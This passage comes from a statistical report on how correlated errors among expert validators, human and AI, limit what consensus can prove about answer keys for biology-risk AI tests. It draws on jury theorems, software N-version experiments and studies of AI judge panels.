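| Kind of item | Drafted | Chance that all three match | Expected to remain |
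|---|---|---|---|
| Right key | 440 | 73% | 321 |
| Author's slip | 40 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Shared mistaken belief | 20 | 73% | 15 |

The rule works very well against slips, cutting the share of wrong keys from 12% to about 4%. But errors from a shared belief made up 4.0% of the drafts and make up 4.3% of the finished test. Requiring six validators to agree instead of three would shrink the test from about 335 items to 244 and leave that share unchanged.

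The numbers are invented, and shared errors of this kind may be much rarer in real tests. But however common they are, a consensus rule can't reduce their share of the test as long as validators approve them as readily as correct answers.

The rule also throws out 119 sound items, which are unlikely to be a random selection. A virologist who has worked for years with an unusual cell line may write a correct item that two out of three reviewers get wrong. A consensus rule drops such items, so the finished test leans towards what most specialists already believe.

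Validators can reach consensus by voting separately or by discussing each item. One objection is enough to remove an item in a separate vote, but in a discussion the objector may persuade the others that the key is wrong, as happened with the mycoplasma statement in the cell-culture example, or may give way to more senior colleagues. BioTIER's three rounds could have worked either way. A test owner who records everyone's first answer before the discussion can later report how often the discussion changed a key, and in which direction.

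Deleting disputed items can also leave related mistakes undetected. If an objection was correct, the mistaken belief behind that answer key may have produced other wrong keys that nobody objected to. An owner who finds out who was right can look for those other errors.

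## What agreement can prove when validators share errors

The argument for asking several validators instead of one goes back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied how often a majority vote gives the right answer to a question with two possible answers, such as whether an answer key is correct. His jury theorem requires that every voter have the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the voters' errors be independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance that the next voter will be wrong. If both conditions hold, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

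If three validators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and with eleven such validators the figure is 98.8%. A unanimous verdict from three is also strong evidence, because all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 64 cases out of 65.

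Validators who work alone can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume otherwise, because people who never communicate may still rely on the same misleading evidence or think in the same concepts. The three people who got the rolling-circle question wrong could make the same error without conferring because they had all learned the same rule at school.

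Applying the theorem separately to each kind of item would not make it hold for items that invite the same textbook error. Validators' mistakes on those items may be independent of one another, but most validators are wrong, so the theorem's other condition fails and extra votes make the majority less likely to be right. If each validator has only a 20% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 10.4% of the time and a majority of eleven only 1.2%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two conditions almost never hold together in realistic cases. The encyclopedia still describes it as plausible that larger groups do better, but not that very large ones become infallible.

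### A thousand items and three validators

Suppose a test has 1,000 draft items, 100 of which have wrong answer keys. Three validators check every item, and the test's owner removes any item that at least one of them objects to. Each validator catches 80% of the wrong keys and, to keep the arithmetic simple, never objects to a right one.

If the three validators err independently, a wrong key remains only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. On average, 0.8 of the 100 wrong keys remain, so the share of wrong keys falls from 10% to less than 0.1%.

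Now suppose that all three validators share a mistaken belief, perhaps learned from the same supervisor, that leads them to accept 30 of the wrong keys. The 80% catch rate then applies only to the other 70, of which 0.56 survive, so about 31 wrong keys remain and make up 3.3% of the finished test.

The comparison is a little unfair because the shared belief also makes each validator less accurate, so each now catches 56 of the 100 wrong keys instead of 80. Three independent validators who each caught 56% would let 8.5 wrong keys through. So of the 30 or so extra wrong keys that get through, about eight are due to lower accuracy and about 22 to the validators making the same mistakes.

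Hiring more people with the same training barely helps. After nine such validators, almost the only wrong keys left are the 30 shared errors, so a tenth would remove about 0.00003 wrong keys on average. A fourth validator who did not hold the belief, and who also caught 80% of the shared errors, would remove about 24.

This result depends on an invented figure, the 30 wrong keys out of 100 that rest on a shared belief. If there were only three, about four wrong keys would survive in total. Most of those would still be shared errors, because three competent validators catch nearly all the others.

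### How many independent validators a panel is worth

The effective number of validators shows how much dependence between them reduces the information they give. It is the number of fully independent validators who would give as much information as the actual, partly dependent ones.

The derivation is simplest for numerical estimates. Suppose *k* validators each estimate the percentage of cells that will survive freezing, and the test's owner averages their answers. Each validator's error averages zero and has the same variance, σ² (the average squared error). The errors of any two validators have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

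The variance of the summed errors has *k* terms of σ², one for each validator, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. To get the variance of the average, divide by *k*²:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*

For *n* independent validators, the variance of the average is just σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

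As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 3 validators | 10 validators | 100 validators | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If validators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of validators is worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and found that the upper limits on this number tend to be remarkably low. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu restate their formula and attribute the correlation to what experts in one field usually share, such as their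 training and the data they see.

This formula requires the correlation between validators' *errors*, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their answers. Two perfect experts always give the same answers but make no errors. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which *Time* magazine staff forecast the number of pages sold each year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. A ceiling based on that figure would be too low to the extent that the forecasts agreed because they were right. Separating shared accuracy from shared error requires knowing the true page numbers.

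The formula is also only a rough guide for verdicts of "right" or "wrong", because the effective number understates how persistent an error is when every validator shares it. With the shared belief in the 1,000-item example, the validators' misses on the wrong keys have a correlation of 0.55, so the three are equivalent to 1.43 independent validators, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.83. If 1.83 independent validators each missed 44% of the wrong keys, about 22 of the 100 would survive (0.44 to the power 1.83). But 30 survive no matter how many people with the same belief check the test.

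*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and gets an effective number of 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

### When everyone sees the same evidence

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) examined what happens to Condorcet's theorem when jurors share the same evidence. In their model, the truth influences the votes only through the evidence. Each juror interprets the evidence independently and is more likely than not to reach the conclusion that an ideal observer would draw from it.

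Adding jurors still helps, because individual misreadings cancel out. With enough jurors, the majority almost certainly reaches the conclusion the evidence best supports. But the evidence may be misleading, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As jurors are added, the chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches, but never exceeds, the chance that the evidence points the right way.

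The model also shows why the votes aren't independent in Condorcet's sense. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and watches ten jurors vote "not guilty" would conclude that the evidence must be very misleading and expect the eleventh juror to make the same mistake.

Dietrich and List also worked out how confident one can be after a unanimous vote. Let *r* be the chance, before anyone checks, that an answer key is right. Let *c* be the chance that the evidence supports the key if it is right, and *m* the chance that the evidence supports it if it is wrong. As the number of validators grows, the chance that a unanimously approved key is right approaches

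1 / [1 + ((1 − *r*)/*r*) × (*m*/*c*)]

In the 1,000-item example, *r* is 0.9, *c* is 1, and *m* is 0.3 because the shared belief supports 30 of the 100 wrong keys. The result is 96.8%, the 900 right keys divided by the 930 that everyone would approve. Adding validators who see the same evidence could never make an owner 99% sure of each key. Dietrich and List make the same point about criminal trials, where even a unanimous jury of ten million might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

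Validators fit this model less well than jurors do, because jurors must ignore anything they learn outside the courtroom, while validators can draw on further reading or their own laboratory work. A validator who once ran the experiment in question has separate evidence, so their vote can raise the limit, unlike the vote of someone who knows the technique only from the review article that everybody cites. An NDA makes validators more like jurors, because they can't discuss the question with a colleague who has done the work.

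### Some items are hard for everyone

People who have never met and were trained in different places can still fail on the same items, because some items are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers were trying to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. They hoped that different versions would fail on different inputs.

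Let θ be the difficulty of an item, meaning the share of all possible validators who would get it wrong. Two validators chosen at random both fail on that item with probability θ². Across the whole test, the chance that both fail is the average of θ². The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so if *p* is the average difficulty,

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ)

Independence would predict *p*². The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every item is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

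They illustrate the effect with two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and one condition is picked at random, with equal probability, for both coins. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin influences the other.

The difference can be much larger. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If programs failed independently, two would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example they do so on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as many. Nearly all the inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, so the failures are concentrated on the few hard ones. For the same reason, a low error rate is no evidence of independence, as Eckhardt and Lee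 point out. Validators may make very few mistakes and still make most of them on the same items.

The shared belief in the 1,000-item example is an extreme case of difficulty. Thirty of the wrong keys have a difficulty of 1, because everyone misses them, and the other 70 have a difficulty of 0.2. The average is 0.44 and the variance 0.134, so two validators both miss a wrong key with probability 0.194 + 0.134, or 0.328. About 33 of the 100 get past both, compared with 19 under independence. (Dividing the variance by *p*(1 − *p*) gives the correlation of 0.55 used earlier.)

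The arithmetic is the same whether validators all miss an item because they had the same teacher or because the problem is very hard. But an equally skilled validator who trained elsewhere may spot an error that came from the teacher, and will probably miss the item too if it is too hard for anyone in the field.

Variation in difficulty can raise the number of validators needed even when no item fools most people. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations of programs, the average program failed two times in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10% of them to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with this variation in difficulty it would take seventeen.

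When an item fools most specialists, the voting rule makes a big difference. Suppose 80% of specialists would miss a particular wrong key, and eleven of them check it. A majority will object only 1.2% of the time, but if a single objection is enough to remove the item, they will catch the error 91% of the time. The single-objection rule also removes sound items. If each validator independently objects to 5% of right keys, eleven validators would remove 43% of the items with right keys.

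### People who find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all programmers come from one population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption. They let programs come from different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If one validator uses method A and another uses method B, then

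P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if items that are hard by one method tend to be hard by the other, and negative if they tend to be easy by the other. When it is negative, the validators' mistakes overlap less than independence would predict.

Suppose half of a test's wrong answer keys concern theory and half concern bench work. A theorist misses 10% of the wrong keys about theory and 50% of those about bench work, for an average of 30%. Two such theorists both miss a wrong key 13% of the time. A theorist and a bench scientist with the opposite pattern both miss it only 5% of the time, which is better than the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

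The bench scientist does not need to be as accurate as the theorist. One who missed 60% of the wrong keys about theory and 40% of those about bench work would miss half of all wrong keys, far more than a second theorist would. Yet 13% of wrong keys would get past both validators whether the first theorist was paired with this bench scientist or with the second theorist. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result by Robin Hogarth for averaged estimates, in which adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate ones.

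In the 1,000-item example, about 31 wrong keys got past the three validators who shared the belief. A fourth validator who did not hold it, and who caught only half of the remaining errors, would remove about 15. Additional validators who held the belief could remove far fewer, however many there were and however excellent.

This is encouraging but hard to use. Littlewood and colleagues caution that people seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of different methods well enough to choose a good pair, and that a method can be too unreliable to be worth adding for variety. They doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. It is safer to conclude only that if two methods have different patterns of difficulty but are equally reliable on average, a pair using both will on average do better than a pair using the same method, even if the covariance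 is positive.

Littlewood and Miller's result implies that a panel of five using three equally good methods is better split 2–2–1 than 3–1–1 if one success is enough, as when a single objection removes an item. Littlewood and colleagues note that, with majority voting, one can construct cases where three people using a mix of methods do worse than three using the same method.

These results are also averages over everyone who might have served as a validator. The errors of a particular pair may overlap much more or much less than average, which matters a lot if only four people can read the item. Choosing a virologist from another country or branch of the field makes it more likely that the two validators find different questions hard, but only measuring the overlap would show whether they do.

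### The same votes from knowledge and from error

In principle, a test's owner could look for shared errors in the validators' voting records. The records don't contain enough information to find them.

Suppose the owner has a complete record of the votes of two of the validators who share the belief in the 1,000-item example. Now suppose that the belief behind the 30 items is true and nothing else is different. Those 30 keys are then right, and the validators approve them because they know the subject. The table gives the expected results.

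| | Shared belief is false | Shared belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| Items both approve | 932.8 | 932.8 |
| Items both reject | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Items on which they disagree | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Agreement | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Wrong keys both approve | 32.8 | 2.8 |

The votes are the same in both columns, but the number of wrong keys that both validators approve differs by a factor of nearly twelve. More sophisticated statistics can't distinguish the columns, because they are calculated from the same votes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.79 in both. Determining which column describes the test requires other evidence, such as a laboratory result.

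*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by logic alone. Its method uses the pattern of disagreement to work out which combinations of expert accuracy are possible, but it can't establish whether the answer key is right. The paper criticises the common practice of treating a rate such as 80% agreement as support for a key. Some evidence from real forecasts also supports this conclusion. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed expert judgments of values that later became known and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

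Very frequent agreement can suggest that validators aren't independent. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often independent advisers should disagree. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will be on each side in about 61% of cases. If such a panel hardly ever splits, its members probably aren't independent. However, the questions might just be easy, so this inference requires knowing how accurate the advisers are on each kind of question. Even if the panel is clearly dependent, its members may be relying on a common truth or a common mistake.

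Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if a question has only one right answer and two validators give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. An outsider can be sure of this without knowing any virology. If two validators disagree on 20% of such questions, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one validator is wrong on at least 10% of the questions. The 80% on which they agree provide no similar guarantee, since the validators could both be right on all of those questions or both wrong on all of them.

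The 22 disagreements in the table prove that the two validators made at least 22 errors between them. They made 28 if the shared belief is true and 88 if it is false. The bound is correct in both cases, but it is far below 88 because an error that both validators make on the same item produces no disagreement.

The guarantee holds only if there is one right answer and both validators understood the question the same way. It doesn't cover judgments about whether an item matters for risk, or items with ambiguous wording, like the mycoplasma statement.

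Discussion can destroy this information. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a panel of AI judges that voted, debated and voted again. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 cases, and the vote was split in 16 of them, which gave a reason to check those cases. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 cases, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous, so a split vote no longer marked any of the errors. Human experts may well argue more productively than these judges.

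## Experiments on whether independent workers make the same mistakes

A test's owner can use theory to work out how much harm shared errors would do, but not how common they are. To measure that, an experimenter has to give the same problems to several people who work separately, and has to know the right answers. Software engineers did this in the 1980s to test whether voting programs of the kind Eckhardt and Lee had modelled failed independently.

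### Twenty-seven programs and a million test cases

The best-known test is the 1986 experiment that Knight and Leveson later defended in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program had to take up to 100 simulated radar points, check 15 geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from essentially the same short specification, which let them choose their own methods.

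Each program first had to pass 200 test cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. A program failed a case if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, less than 1% of the total. If failures were independent, two programs that failed *F*₁ and *F*₂ times would be expected to fail together on *F*₁ × *F*₂ / 1,000,000 cases. Adding this up for all 351 pairs of programs gives about 128 cases, or 127 after correcting for the few cases counted more than once because three programs failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the expected number.

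| Programs failing on the same case | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | 0.5 | 704 |
| Total | 127 | 1,255 |

On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

The overlap varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although less than one joint failure would be expected by chance. Another Irvine program failed on 260 cases, none of which it shared with any Virginia program. An average correlation between validators could similarly hide that two people make identical mistakes and a third makes completely different ones.

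Voting still helped a lot. Single programs failed about 700 times in a million, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times, averaged over all possible groups of three. If the failures had been independent, those votes would have failed only about once in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than thirty.

### The same errors at both universities

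Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. One of these shared faults arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by picking one point and measuring the angle between the directions to the other two. For points on a line, the angle is 180 degrees if the chosen point is in the middle and zero if it is at one end. More than one programmer allowed for only one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

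Four programmers made a different mistake. They compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. This made the four programs fail hundreds of times in total, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight cases. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors had caused correlated failures, because some special cases were difficult in several parts of the problem. Knowing whether two validators share a wrong belief is therefore not enough to tell how often they will miss the same items, and interviewing them about their training would not reveal it either.

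The experiment's most useful result for this subject is that programmers with different backgrounds made the same errors. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart, so the shared errors weren't confined to students with the same teachers. Programmers with very different levels of experience also produced faults that led to correlated failures. One was an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, and another was a Virginia student with none.

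This suggests that parts of the problem itself were hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model. Broadly similar schooling could still be a cause, since both groups had learned geometry and programming in American universities, possibly from the same textbooks. Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, as a consensus rule does with mistakes in test items.

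The result is a little discouraging for an owner choosing validators, because recruiting from a second university is a cheap and obvious way to make a panel more diverse, and here it did not prevent a large overlap in mistakes. The experiment did not compare mixed groups of programs with groups from one university, so the second university may still have reduced the overlap.

### What the critics said

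Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of voting software, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. This report takes their criticisms from their opponents, Knight and Leveson, who quote them at length in their reply.

One complaint was that the programs had not been developed carefully enough. Avizienis wrote that the results measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". His former student Mark Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their programs, and that the 200 cases only screened programs for fitness for the experiment. The students' programs also failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Knight and Leveson agreed that nobody should write life-critical software this way, but saw no evidence that a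 stricter process would make the remaining failures independent.

The critics also thought the task was too small to allow much variety. Its specification was six pages long, while the one in a later UCLA study was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate steps, which left programmers less room to differ.

That UCLA study seemed to contradict Knight and Leveson's, because its six programs had contained only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail on the same case, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had tested this. A separate NASA-led project tested it on 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to UCLA's, and its researchers also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.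 One of those researchers was John Kelly, who had criticised the 1986 experiment.

Joseph also objected that a vote produces a wrong result only if most programs make *similar* errors, because the system can detect the disagreement if they fail in different ways. This objection matters more for validators than for missiles. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when it needs to give one. They had also voted on each output separately, as critics suggested, and got the same results.

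Their answer makes sense for an interceptor, which has to act immediately. A test's owner has time to check, and if three validators give three different wrong answers, the owner at least knows that something needs checking. But a true-or-false statement has only one wrong answer, so two validators who both get it wrong necessarily agree.

The narrow conclusion that the failures were not independent for this program still holds despite these objections. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs, and they never claimed that voting was useless.

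### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They had 23 models, mostly different generations of a few companies' products, each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screen, and 27 of those never failed on a million new cases. Among the 48, two or more failed together on 429 cases, against 115 expected.

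The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the faulty programs measured the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter contains all of them. Agents from different companies made this error, in all three languages.

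Developers train AI agents on overlapping collections of text, so this experiment can't separate hard problems from shared learning any better than the original could. It does show that using different agent systems may do little to prevent shared mistakes. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different systems in which both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

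Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority votes among three and five programs achieved 43% and 44%, respectively, of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. Using a different model helped more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. For a test's owner, the equivalent of using a different model would be finding a different kind of expert, which is much harder than giving the same experts a new form.

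### Human experts and questions with known answers

Estimating a quantity within one's own field is more like checking an answer key than writing a program is. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have collected many such estimates from experts. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, analysed 28 panels on subjects from the spread of pollution to office rents. Each panel had answered some questions whose true values the researchers knew or later learned.

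Kallen and Cooke recorded only whether each expert's central estimate was above or below the truth. If the experts' errors are independent, one expert's overestimate should not change the chance that the next expert overestimates too. They simulated the pattern of errors that independence would produce, and rejected independence when the real pattern was more extreme than 95% of the simulations.

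They could run this test on 26 panels and rejected independence for 12. They remark that this may be less dependence than many people would have expected. But the test had little chance of detecting dependence in panels with few known answers. It rejected independence for 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 known answers but only one of the 14 with fewer, so the panels that passed may have had too few known answers to judge.

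In one panel, eight experts on atmospheric dispersion (how material spreads through the air) answered 23 questions with known values. All eight erred in the same direction on ten of them. Given how often each expert over- and underestimated, fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between experts was 0.55, so by the usual formula the eight were equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts. A panel of five property investment managers had an average correlation of 0.32 and was equivalent to about 2.2 independent experts, although the test did not reject independence for that panel.

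These measurements are the most relevant of the group because the subjects were specialists answering questions in their own field. But estimating a number differs from validation. An expert who doesn't know the number has to guess, and a whole profession may lean towards caution and guess too low. A validator judging whether a cell culture is contaminated is choosing between stated alternatives, and may know the answer. The measurements also count only the direction of each error, so eight experts who were all slightly too low count the same as eight who were all far too low.

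### Panels of AI judges

The most detailed recent measurements come from panels of AI models that mark answers, because researchers can ask models thousands of questions at little cost. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the source of the effective number of 2.18 in the theory above, used nine models from seven model families. Each model classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.

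All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and wrong on the 51 mentioned earlier. They all chose the same wrong answer on 29 of those 51 and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22, where a careful owner would at least have seen the disagreement. The nine were therefore unanimous on 319 items, and their answer was right on 90.9% of them. That is useful, but if the nine had erred independently, their unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

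"Right" here means the answer that most of 100 human annotators chose. On ambiguous sentences, the majority's opinion may be no more correct than the minority's. The study therefore repeated the exercise on a test with fixed labels, in which a judge picks the better of two responses. The nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones on that test, so the result doesn't depend on treating a human majority as correct.

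The study also tested whether hard items explained the judges' shared errors, using disagreement among human annotators as the measure of difficulty. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges erred independently, or 13.5% when items were sorted more finely. The real share could be larger, because human disagreement may be a poor guide to what models find hard. The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

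Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found more independence in a panel of ten judges, made up of five fairly small models that were each used with two different sets of instructions. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which made the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth only 1.4 independent judges.

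The three strong models still reached 93.3% by majority vote, while a panel of five weak and six strong models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but reached only 91.5%, so that isn't a reason to prefer weak judges. A panel's errors can be very independent because it makes many of them. Still, if a test's owner recruits the three most eminent people in a field, the strong models' results give some reason to doubt that the experts' few remaining mistakes will be unrelated.

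None of these numbers can be applied to virologists, because an effective number depends on both the panel and the questions. The same ten judges in Hossain and colleagues' study had effective numbers of 3.5, 3.4 and 2.9 on three sets of questions. Hossain and colleagues warn against assuming that the figures transfer to very different judges or tasks.

It is unclear whether virologists' errors overlap more or less than models' errors. They might overlap less, because virologists have worked with different viruses and seen different experiments fail, whereas models learn from much the same text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten human annotators on its sentence tasks were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This is probably an overestimate, because the annotators' own majority defined the right answer. Validators' errors could also overlap more than those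 annotators' did, because validators, unlike the annotators, are specialists who may have read the same few papers on one virus, perhaps in the same laboratory.

### When workers see each other's answers

The programmers and the AI judges worked separately, but validators often don't. Researchers disagree somewhat about what happens when people see each other's answers.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of twelve. The students estimated quantities such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border or the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or neither between rounds.

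Seeing other people's estimates greatly narrowed the spread, but the error of the group's combined estimate fell only slightly, and not significantly. The students still became more confident. The true value also tended to end up near the edge of the range of estimates instead of the middle. An outsider who saw only the final answers would therefore have found a confident group in close agreement, even though its accuracy had barely improved.

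Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, got a more favourable result. Students in Pennsylvania answered alone, had 90 seconds to exchange estimates and reasons in an online chat, and then answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of 16 questions, while people who worked alone throughout did not improve on any.

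The two results are more compatible than they seem, because Lorenz and colleagues looked at the error of the group's combined estimate and Gürçay and colleagues compared the errors of individuals. Suppose the true value is 110 and two people guess 80 and 120, which average to 100. If they talk and both settle on 100, their average squared error as individuals falls from 500 to 100, but the group's combined estimate is still 100 and so is no more accurate than before.

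Discussion can also add knowledge. This is a plausible reason for part of the improvement in Pennsylvania, where people could explain their reasoning, unlike in Zurich, where they saw only numbers. A virologist can tell the others, for example, that a certain dye fades in sunlight, which a vote can't convey. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends on the conditions, including how the first estimates are distributed. It isn't safe to assume that discussion always worsens a panel's judgment, even though it can hide who disagreed at first.

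### The missing measurement

None of these experiments involved people checking dangerous biology questions, and the public descriptions of VCT, HPCT and BioTIER include no measurement of shared error among their validators. A test's owner may have measured it privately or published the result somewhere less visible. Without that result, outsiders can't tell whether three virologists' approval of an item amounts to nearly three independent opinions or little more than one.

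Such a measurement would need several validators' first answers to a fair number of items whose correct answers are known. Suppose two validators are each wrong on 10% of items. Over 100 items, they should both be wrong on one if their errors are independent, and on about five if the correlation is 0.4. Over 20 items, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, so an owner who saw no joint errors would learn almost nothing about whether the validators' errors are independent.

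## Studies of reviewers who are close to the work they judge

The programmers and students in those experiments had no stake in the answers, but validators often have a conflict of interest. Nobody seems to have published a study of how such conflicts affect validators, but several large studies cover scientists who review grants and papers in their own fields.

### Which way a conflict pushes

A validator may have written the item they are checking. Authors have reason to defend their own answer keys, and even an author willing to admit mistakes will probably reread the item with the same misunderstanding that produced any error. An author's approval of their own key therefore adds almost no evidence that it is correct.

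A validator who works with the author could lean either way. Friendship favours approval, while rivalry favours an objection.

Before a test is released, its maker wants employees to find errors, because outsiders who find them later will embarrass it. After release, admitting an error means revising published scores, so the same employees have a reason to leave the answer key alone. When items are withheld, outsiders are unlikely to find the errors, which weakens the incentive to look hard before release.

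A validator paid by the company whose model takes the test might want a low score, since a low score means fewer restrictions. But it's hard to lower the score without knowing the model's answers, because a wrong answer key can raise or lower it. A validator who has seen the answers could challenge only the keys the model matched or, to make the model look more capable, only those it missed. The test's owner can prevent both by finishing validation before the model takes the test or by hiding the model's marks from validators. The auditors of the bioengineering test BioEVAL, for example, did not know which questions the models had missed.

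A reviewer's public position on AI risk strongly affects whether they think an item matters for risk, though it has little effect on whether they think a cell culture is contaminated. Someone who has warned for years about AI-assisted attacks will probably find more items relevant than a sceptic will.

Knowing that a validator has a conflict of interest isn't enough to predict their verdict. If two validators have opposite stakes, their biases may partly cancel out, but if they share the same stake, they will make the same mistakes more often.

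### Grant reviewers who know the field

A reviewer who favours work close to their own may be biased, or may have noticed merits that others missed. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to separate these explanations using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the method in detail and covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005.

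Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants who were close to reviewers with those who weren't would confuse closeness with quality. NIH committees have both permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones. The two groups have similar scientific records, but the permanent members have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

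She also needed a measure of quality that worked for rejected applications. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already and publish it whether or not they win. Li counted the later citations to papers that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have funded them.

In simplified form, her model is

chance of funding = *a* + *bQ* + *cR* + *dRQ*

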